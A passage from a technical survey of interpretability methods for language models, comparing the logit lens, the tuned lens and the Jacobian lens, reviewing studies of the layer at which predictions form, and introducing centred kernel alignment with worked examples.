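The choice of lens also affects the measured saturation layer. Belrose and colleagues compared this layer with a measure of difficulty in Pythia 12B, how late in training the model's answer to a question stopped changing. One would expect questions that the model learned late to settle in later layers too. The correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two with the logit lens. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. A study of those two tasks would therefore have reached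 opposite conclusions with the two lenses. The logit lens did better on three other tasks, so the tuned lens isn't uniformly superior.

The choice between the logit lens and a fitted lens sometimes hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with a tuned lens and found no sign of a significant change, though it describes this check as exploratory. A fitted lens can also do worse. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the hidden states of image patches in four vision-language models. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable states by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in early layers, but the share fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

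Information may be present in earlier layers even when both lenses decode the prediction only in later ones. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a study by Nadaf of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the logit lens, a tuned lens and a small neural probe all failed to decode the answer, yet adding a vector that represents the task steered the model's output.

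### Does the fitted map do the later layers' work?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to reproduce the final output, so it tends to learn whatever the later layers usually add. In the rotated example, suppose that layer 3 undoes the rotation and then adds (1.9, 0) for every text. Training would set the bias term to (1.9, 0), and the tuned lens would give "Paris" 88% after layer 2, the same probability as in the model's final output. The heatmap would then show the model's confidence one layer too early.

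The first row of Balogh's table covers the state before any layer has run, when it contains only the current token and its position. The tuned lens is still right 3.5% of the time, against 0.7% for the logit lens. Since no layer has run, the difference must come from the fitted map, presumably because it favours common words or words that often follow the current one.

The usual defence of fitted lenses is that an affine map is too weak to do much of the model's computation. It receives one position at a time, so it cannot fetch information from earlier positions. It also cannot check whether two signals match. Suppose the answer should be "yes" if two statements are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens's score for "yes" over "no" has the form $ax + by + c$. This score must be positive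 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores in each pair add up to $a + b + 2c$, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ works. A feed-forward block can solve this problem easily.

Recalling a fact may need much less than that. If a state contains one direction for "France" and another for "capital city", an affine map can raise the scores of all French things and of all capitals, and "Paris" scores highest because it gets both increases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, cites earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues in which a linear approximation reproduced much of how a transformer maps a subject to one of its attributes.

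Their own results, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, show that a map can anticipate the answer from even less information. In one prompt, the model has to work out that a planet is Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens, which they introduce, shows "color", then "Mars" and then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward. In their explanation, early states reveal what type of word is coming, and the tuned lens then names the most likely word of that type. They call the tuned lens "too good at its job" because it skips the intermediate steps and predicts the output directly.

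In the layers before 34, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, and without its bias term the lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens. The bias term is the same for every prompt, so the improvement at those depths contained no information about the prompt.

The reply is right that an affine map cannot replace a deep computation, but that does not show that the model has formed its prediction as early as the fitted lens indicates. A map that has learned which colours are common can produce "red" without identifying the planet in the prompt.

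### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the effect of a small change. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$. The final-layer state at the same position or a later one, $t'$, then changes by approximately $K\delta$, where

$$K = \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}$$

This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes with the $j$-th number of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt, because the same concept has different consequences in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the part that holds generally, so they averaged over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

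$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$. In the residual stream, the final state at a position is $h^{(l)}$ plus everything that later layers add there, so its derivative with respect to $h^{(l)}$ is $I$ plus the derivative of those additions. If the additions did not depend on $h^{(l)}$, the second term would be zero and the identity would be correct. At the last layer nothing remains to be added, so the two lenses agree there (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

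In the rotated example, layer 3 undoes the rotation and adds the constant (1.9, 0). The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian contains only the reversed rotation. The three lenses then read the state after layer 2 as follows:

| Lens | Vector it decodes | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1.0, 1.1) | 6% | 49% |
| J-lens | (1.1, 1.0) | 50% | 45% |
| Tuned lens | (3.0, 1.0) | 88% | 12% |

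The J-lens corrects for the change of direction but doesn't add what layer 3 contributes. Unlike the tuned lens, it also has no bias term, so if a model relies on a constant offset from its later layers, the J-lens omits that offset, as the logit lens does.

Real layers are more complicated than this. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. If the later layers rotated a state 90 degrees to the left on half of the prompts and 90 degrees to the right on the other half, the two matrices would average to zero.

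Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the matrix that a least-squares fit would find. A one-dimensional example shows why the Gaussian condition matters. Suppose the later layers turn $h$ into $h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1.

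In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. They offer this as the reason the J-lens fails early on. Ostrow and colleagues doubt that the Gaussian argument explains why the lens works where it does, since hidden states contain a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In their own analysis, the lens favours a direction if small changes along it have large effects on the final state and those effects are similar across later positions and texts. A document's topic would meet both conditions, but the next word's part of speech changes from token to token, so the average suppresses it.

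Even where the Gaussian argument holds, the J-lens and the tuned lens have different targets, because the tuned lens predicts the output at the current position while the J-lens also averages over effects on later positions. The tuned lens is a trained map, so it can exploit any pattern in the data, such as the tendency of texts about France and capitals to continue with "Paris", whereas the J-lens uses derivatives, which depend only on how the later layers respond to a slight change in the state.

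### What the comparisons found

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token, like "Mars" above. The J-lens ranked these words highest of the three on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme planning in poetry and typo correction. The tuned lens came last. It found almost none of the words on associations and poetry, probably because the next token at the tested position was only a full stop or a line break.

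They also removed the direction that each lens assigns to the intermediate word. On the multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other two. Swapping one intermediate word for another also worked best with J-lens directions.

When the task was to match the model's next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens did worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The researchers call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they did not design the J-lens to predict the output.

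The differences between the lenses also depend on depth. Up to about layer 33, all three gave mostly noise. Between roughly layers 38 and 58, the J-lens showed intermediate words that the logit lens mostly did not. From about layer 62, the logit lens also began to show them, while the tuned lens continued to show the output. In the last few layers, all three agreed. The J-lens therefore works at earlier layers than the logit lens, but not at the earliest ones. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing of this kind or whether the lens fails to read it.

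These tests were chosen for the paper that introduced the J-lens, and they favour a method that finds single-word concepts. The paper still reports that the logit lens finds much of the same content in the layers where it works, and calls it very useful in practice.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting drift. The J-lens also differs from the logit lens by counting effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that count only the current position or only later ones, and describe the results as fairly consistent. But a researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work concludes from the same results that versions restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens, and that most of the gain therefore comes from future tokens.

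The column for "France" in "The capital of France is" shows how this could happen. The next word is "is", so a lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show "Paris" there. If the state at "France" already encodes "Paris" for use later in the sentence, changing that part of the state affects later outputs, and the J-lens can detect it. The reviewer adds that the scores may understate the benefit of correcting drift, because a word counts as found if it appears at any layer, including late ones where the logit lens already works.

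If he is right, a word in the J-lens at layer 40 is often a sign of what the model may output at some point, but weak evidence of what it would output next. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish lenses that estimate the next token from one that describes how a state influences outputs in general.

Several groups have tried to improve the averaging. Yan and colleagues used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects and recovered more of the correct intermediate words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. *R-lens* is a variant aimed at the early layers.

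### The tests on GPT-2

The J-lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token on 60 prompts not used for fitting. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens kept it within the top 43 throughout. In GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens won at 1 of 23 layers, by a single rank, at around rank 220.

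The original fit used only 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. A second fit with 150 sequences also lost at all 11 layers. In Anthropic's tests on intermediate words, the J-lens beat the other lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts.

How the fit treated the first few positions mattered more. GPT-2's hidden states have extremely large norms there, as Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium. Leaving the first 16 positions out of the fit improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens's average rank.

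*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of the method, also found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in GPT-2 Medium. It traces the problem to a few directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies about ten times as strongly as the rest, and that favour grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian, $J_l + \lambda I$, improved the scores in every layer. Some improvement is expected because a very large $\lambda$ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian apparently helped too. The analysis covers one model and one metric, and some of its results use only 32 samples.

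Rank scores can overstate how much a lens extracts from the hidden state, which affects any such comparison. GPT-2's final LayerNorm ends by adding a learned constant vector $\beta$. After multiplication by the unembedding matrix, this vector adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, given by $W_U\beta$, whatever the hidden state contains. In the GPT-2 test, these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. Frequent tokens therefore rank highly even if the lens extracts nothing from the state, and many correct answers are frequent tokens.

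Subtracting the fixed points worsened the right token's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Randomly ordering GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a much better average rank than the J-lens's, about 25,000. The logit lens still ranked the right token better than the J-lens at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain why the J-lens did worse.

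The J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers when the test kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries. But it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Its score had improved because it ranked common tokens highly regardless of the text. A comparison of ranks should therefore include a baseline that orders the vocabulary by frequency alone.

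Next-token rank is the right test of the J-lens for finding the layer where the next-word prediction forms, and the J-lens does poorly on it in both GPT-2 and Claude. But it isn't a fair test of Anthropic's claims about intermediate words, because Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at matching the next token. The analysis by Ostrow and colleagues also predicts that averaging will suppress information that changes from one token to the next.

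The GPT-2 test also measured prediction of tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. The J-lens did worse there too, by 8 to 9 nats per token at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, where a nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. This result is harder to dismiss, although predicting the exact word several positions ahead is a stricter task than revealing a concept the model might eventually mention. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2 models, which leaves the J-lens little drift to correct. GPT-Neo and BLOOM would better test whether it can correct drift.

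## At what depth do predictions appear?

The layer at which a prediction appears depends on the lens and on what the researcher compares the decoded token with. Some studies compare it with the token the model finally predicts. Their curves always end at 100%, because the last layer's reading is the model's prediction. Others compare it with the correct answer. Balogh's accuracies for GPT-2 Small use the word that actually came next, and they end at 39%. Tracking the model's own token shows when its output settles, whether or not that output is right, while tracking the correct answer can also reveal an answer that later layers replace.

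*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tracks the token each model finally predicts through the layers of four open models: GPT2-XL, with 48 layers, and Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, with 32 each. It uses the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released for these models.

### Common words in the early layers

The team counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia and sorted the vocabulary into four groups: the ten most common tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest. They then cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had the models predict the next token and recorded the lens's top token after every layer.

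The ten most common tokens account for 23% to 25% of the text, depending on the tokenizer. In Pythia-6.9B, they make up more than three quarters of the top tokens after the first layer but about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common account for 35% to 40% of the text but only about 10% of the early top tokens, and their share of the top tokens roughly quadruples by the final layer.

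Most early top tokens change by the final layer. In Pythia, when the first layer's top token is one of the ten most common tokens, it differs from the final prediction about 80% of the time. When it is outside the 100 most common, the figure is close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that after one layer, attention has gathered little context and the state has not yet reached the middle feed-forward blocks that recall facts, so a common word is the best guess.

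The top token at the first layer matches the final prediction 20% of the time, which is more than one would expect from a guess that ignores the prompt. Always guessing "the", for example, would match only as often as the model ends up predicting "the". That word makes up 4% to 5% of the text, and its share of final predictions is probably higher because they favour common tokens, but it is unlikely to reach 20%. The first-layer readings therefore probably reflect something about the prompt, such as which word came last.

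### Does the preference for common words come from the model?

Under the plain logit lens, the result reverses, and tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. That group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a badly decoded state will usually produce one of them. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the fitted maps as the only evidence for early common-word guesses. Training fits those maps to the model's final output, so the maps themselves could be introducing the common words.

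The researchers checked for this in two ways. They first averaged each token's probability over many prompts, layer by layer. With the tuned lens, the averages matched those of the final output, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. So the tuned lens does not exaggerate common tokens overall. However, a lens that didn't use the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would also match these averages, and its top token would be the same common word for every prompt. The check therefore doesn't show whether the preference for common tokens comes from the state or from the lens.

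For the second check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so the lens probably doesn't predict "the" so often merely because that word dominates the loss. But the check covers only one token in one model, and the other common tokens kept their full weight.

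Those other tokens could matter because a single direction in hidden-state space can raise the scores of all common tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to approximately the token frequencies of a large text collection, in every model family it examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia). If a fitted map learns to add this direction because doing so helps predict "of" and the comma, it also raises the score of "the". Reducing the weight of all common tokens at once would be a stronger test.

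Gupta and colleagues also argue that training the lens does not explain the preference for common words. They fit each layer's map in the same way, so a bias from training would show up at every layer, but the preference fades with depth. However, a fitted lens would favour common words mostly in early layers even if the states there contained no guess at all. The less a state reveals about the next token, the closer the best-fitting output is to the model's average output, which favours common words.

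The tuned lens results show that an affine map can extract little about the final prediction from the early states, but they don't show that the model already predicts "the" at layer 1. If anything, the low probabilities that the logit lens gives to common words suggest that the early states do not yet favour these words in a form the unembedding matrix can decode, and that later layers add the preference.

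There is better evidence that models fall back on word frequency in their final output. Liu and colleagues split the last state, after normalisation, into a component along the frequency direction and a remainder. The probability of a token $w$ is then approximately

$$p(w) \propto p_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)$ is the token's frequency, $L(w)$ is the part that comes from the remainder, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the state points along the frequency direction. If one token is 100 times as common as another, its frequency gives it a 100-fold advantage when $\lambda$ is 1, a tenfold advantage when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and none when $\lambda$ is 0.

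In Llama models run on Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and it jumped back up when they switched to a different article midway. The models thus rely more on frequency when the context is less informative, as Gupta and colleagues propose for early layers. But Liu and colleagues varied the amount of context and measured only the final layer, so their result makes the proposal more plausible without testing it.

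### Function words, content words and facts

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens again to find the average layer at which the token the model finally predicted first reached the top rank. They sorted the predicted words by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each category. For factual questions, they grouped the answers by number of tokens and kept only the correct ones, so the predicted token was also the correct token.

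| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about layer 5 | about layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 | close to 20 |
| Factual answer of one token | about 15 | about 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | about 25 | about 25 |

Prepositions and punctuation also appeared early. The researchers conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. They also measured the last layer at which the token rose to first place, which is closer to the saturation layer, and found a similar ordering.

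Determiners appear early partly because the lens tends to rank common words highly. Suppose an early layer's top token is "the" for all of 100 prompts, and the model finally predicts "the" for eight of them. All eight determiners then seem to appear at that layer, although the lens gave the same token for every prompt and was wrong on the other 92. Gupta and colleagues recognise that their two results are connected in this way, but the connection weakens the conclusion that the model needs fewer layers to work out a determiner.

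Other evidence suggests that the ordering is at least partly real. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 36 layers, as it answered a graduate-level science question. They decoded each layer with the model's own unembedding matrix, without a fitted map, and compared the resulting distribution with the final layer's. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the answer itself settled late. The answer, "13", settled earlier when the model repeated it. This is a single example, but a fitted map can't be responsible for the pattern.

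Part of speech may matter less than how predictable a word is from the text just before it. In one of Balogh's examples from GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln" follows "Abraham" and, although it is a name, becomes the top prediction after the first layer and stays there. In another, where the missing word is the unit in the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

Predictability also helps to explain why later tokens in a factual answer appear at earlier layers. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model produces "New York City" one token at a time. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. After "New York", "City" is a likely continuation even for a model that hasn't learned where the statue is. The three averages also come from different sets of facts (409,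 846 and 924 prompts), because the model predicts later tokens correctly more often than first ones.

The gap between one-token and longer answers is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a longer answer requires the model to anticipate later tokens. Familiarity could also explain the gap, since tokenizers reserve single tokens mainly for common words, and one-token answers may therefore tend to be more familiar names. The gap disappeared for wrong answers, though later tokens still appeared at earlier layers than first tokens. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 to pick out the responses that stated a false fact and to mark where the fact ended.

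To check these results, the team measured how often an early exit would give the model's final token. At layer 10, it matched almost twice as often when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. In early layers, the later tokens of multi-token answers also matched more often than the first tokens. These rates come from the same tuned lens, so they cannot independently confirm the earlier results. They do show how often stopping early would work, but an engineer would still need a way to decide when to stop, because the final token's part of speech is unknown until the model produces it.

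### Choosing among fixed answers

When a question has a fixed set of answers, the logit lens shows the prediction forming in two stages. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four tasks, including MMLU, a knowledge test with options A to D, and a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, their order changed until one ranked first. In Pythia, option A had some advantage in the middle layers on MMLU, while "positive" led on average until the last layer on the sentiment task.

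The researchers tested the two stages with activation patching, which does not depend on any lens. They took the hidden state at the last position of a sentiment question, where the model was about to answer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. After a swap in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. After a swap in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. From the middle of the network on, the state at the last position therefore determines which set of answers the model chooses from.

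The experiment provides less evidence about the second stage, because the researchers counted only which set the output belonged to, not whether a state from a favourable review produced "positive" in particular. Swapping states between two MMLU questions with different answers could show when the model chooses among the options.

Gupta and colleagues also used the lens to predict the layer where the switch would happen. They chose the first layer where the top four tokens were exactly A, B, C and D, or the top two were "positive" and "negative". This prediction agreed well with the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but was too late in Llama3-8B. In that model, suitable answers appeared in the lens well before the top tokens met this condition, because "neutral" ranked among the top sentiment words although it was not an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes took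 one of the top four places on MMLU.

### Uncertain answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether uncertainty changes the layer at which a model's prediction appears. They applied the tuned lens to five models and 11 collections of multiple-choice questions, treating a wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty. The probability of the label that the model finally chose rose abruptly at nearly the same layer for right and wrong answers.

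In most cases, the model committed to its label at a slightly later layer when its answer was wrong, but the relationship was weak. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of their correlations between wrong answers and commitment layer were positive and 80% were below 0.3. The 85 values they list give 95% and 68% instead, which does not change the conclusion. A correlation of 0.3 means that whether an answer is wrong accounts for 9% of the variation in the commitment layer.

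A wrong answer is also only a rough measure of uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. The probability curves compare the answer labels only with each other, so one label leads even in layers where all of them rank low in the full vocabulary. The curves therefore cannot show the first of the two stages that Gupta and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. For each long written solution, they measured the share of tokens whose predicted distribution first came close to the final layer's in about the last 15% of layers. Solutions with a larger share tended to be correct more often. The correlation averaged 0.687 over eight model settings and four sets of maths and science problems, but individual values ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. Each correlation uses only five points, because they sorted the solutions into five groups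 before comparing them.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the label of a single answer and the other concerns the composition of a long text. A solution with more calculation and fewer stock phrases would have more tokens whose predictions settle in late layers, and it might also be more likely to be correct.

### Harder questions

Studies disagree about whether models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. Agreement between the lens's predictions and the model's final output began to rise sharply around the middle of the network. To study difficulty, they skipped individual layers and measured the effect on later tokens. The layers that mattered were no deeper for harder maths problems or for questions that combine more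 facts. They used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached the same conclusion for the Qwen2.5 family in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. One of their measures is the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the model's final one falls below half its maximum. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this was layer 60 for everyday sentence completion, 57 for school maths and 59 for competition maths. Related models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more depth either. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be erratic. For one small reasoning model, it gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the same three tasks.

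*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports some evidence on the other side. It tests models on stories about family relationships that take between two and ten steps to work out, and uses the logit lens to track the correct answer across layers. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael with the word "daughter". In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for stories with fewer steps. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

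Lower accuracy on long stories may explain part of this, because a curve that ends lower becomes visible at a later layer. However, the total probability of all family words, right or wrong, also rose later for longer stories.

The paper suggests that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The results on function words and multi-token facts make this plausible. Many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict even when the question is hard, and including them in the average would dilute any effect on the few tokens that depend on the question's difficulty. The family stories avoid this problem because they require only a one-token answer.

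They also show how much it can matter which token a study tracks. On the ten-step stories, the correct answer ranked first up to 50% of the time in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10% in the final layer. The top token there was often a blank line, "\_\_\_", perhaps because Microsoft had trained the model on a different prompt format. A study that tracked the model's final token would have found a late prediction of "\_\_\_" and missed the correct answer in earlier layers.

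Training can strengthen the effect of difficulty. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with all weights retrained on the family stories, answers to longer stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models, but these models lost their general language ability. Models retrained only through small adjustments to their attention weights kept that ability and solved short and long stories at similar depths.

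### The position of the relevant text

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) uses long prompts containing several documents, only one of which holds the answer, and varies that document's position. It uses the logit lens to record the layer where the correct answer first becomes the top prediction and the layer from which it remains the top prediction.

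The first layer where the correct answer appeared changed little with the document's position, but the answer settled in a later layer when the document was in the middle. The gap between these two layers was smallest when the document came at the beginning or end, where models also answer such questions most accurately. Recording only the first correct layer would have missed most of this effect. Kongmanee describes the results as preliminary and does not name the model used in this test.

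### Speech and proteins

In models that take speech as input, the output token can become readable well after the meaning of the request does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, gave spoken commands to Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio and analysed 28 layers in each, numbered from 0. A probe identified the speaker's intention best at layers 7 to 14. In Kimi-Audio, the logit lens did not find the model's final token among the top three until layer 19, and its success rate rose sharply at layer 21. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rate reached 40% in the middle layers and rose further from layer 21.

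These models have to infer what the speaker wants before producing the first word of a reply, so a late prediction is reasonable. But the study did not use a fitted lens, so representational drift could also be hiding the token in earlier layers.

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 protein language models from seven families, which predict amino acids instead of words. They compared the tuned lens's top amino acid at each layer with the model's final prediction. In many models, the two agreed fairly often in early layers, and agreement changed little through much of the network. There are only about 20 amino acids, so agreement by chance is far more common than with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

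The researchers also checked how well each layer's probabilities predicted the effects of mutations measured in the laboratory. In ESM2, a widely used model family, the first half of the layers improved these predictions little. The larger versions made most of their gains by the middle layers or soon after, and the last layers added little. ESM3, which also takes a protein's structure as input, barely improved over the first 60% of its layers and made most of its gains after that.

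Many of these predictions seem to form early when judged by agreement with the final output, but the laboratory results suggest that useful predictions come later. The lens may explain part of the difference, because Siji and colleagues used fitted maps to measure agreement but used the model's standard output layer to predict the effects of mutations.

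## What does CKA measure, and how is it estimated?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the hidden states that two layers produce for the same inputs to measure how similarly the layers arrange those inputs. A score of 1 means the arrangements match except for rotation, position and overall size. CKA doesn't decode hidden states into words, and it needs many inputs to produce one score, whereas a lens can decode a single state.

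*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for neural networks, using a formula from earlier work on kernel methods. Two networks don't share a coordinate system, so the 17th number in one network's hidden state need not mean the same thing as the 17th number in another's. Representational drift can cause the same problem between layers of one model. CKA therefore measures how similar the inputs' representations are to each other within each layer, then compares the two resulting patterns of similarity.

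### From hidden states to a score

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ prompts through a model and saves the hidden state at the last token after every layer. The states from one layer form a matrix $X$, with one row per prompt and one column per entry of the hidden state. The states from another layer form a matrix $Y$. Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ must come from the same prompt, but the number of columns may differ. Some studies instead average the states of all tokens in a prompt, or give every token its own row.

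The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average state of each layer from all its rows.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$. This gives the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$, an $n$ by $n$ table. Do the same for $Y$ to get $L = YY^\top$.
3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$ and add up the products.
4. Divide by the value that makes every layer score 1 against itself.

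An entry of $K$ is large and positive if two prompts lie in the same direction from the average state, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. The sum in step 3 is large when the same pairs of prompts have large entries in both tables. Apart from a constant, this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

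The matrix $H$ does the centring, so the formula also works on Gram matrices of states that nobody has centred beforehand. CKA is the normalised version:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}$$

Here $h_{KL}$ is short for $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, while $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ compare each Gram matrix with itself.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It lies between 0 and 1.

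For centred $X$ and $Y$, the same number also comes from comparing columns instead of rows:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how strongly one coordinate of the first layer varies together with one coordinate of the second. This form uses much less memory when there are many inputs. With 100,000 prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while $Y^\top X$ has about 17 million.

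### Four inputs in two dimensions

Suppose a layer maps four inputs to the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, so they are already centred. The Gram matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It records that inputs 1 and 2 are opposites, as are inputs 3 and 4, and that the two pairs are at right angles. The table compares this layer with a second one that changes the states.

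| Change in the second layer | CKA |
|---|---|
| Rotates every state by 90 degrees | 1 |
| Multiplies every state by 10 | 1 |
| Adds (5, 5) to every state | 1 |
| Stretches the first coordinate threefold | 0.78 |
| Deletes the second coordinate | 0.71 |
| Swaps the states of inputs 2 and 3 | 0.50 |

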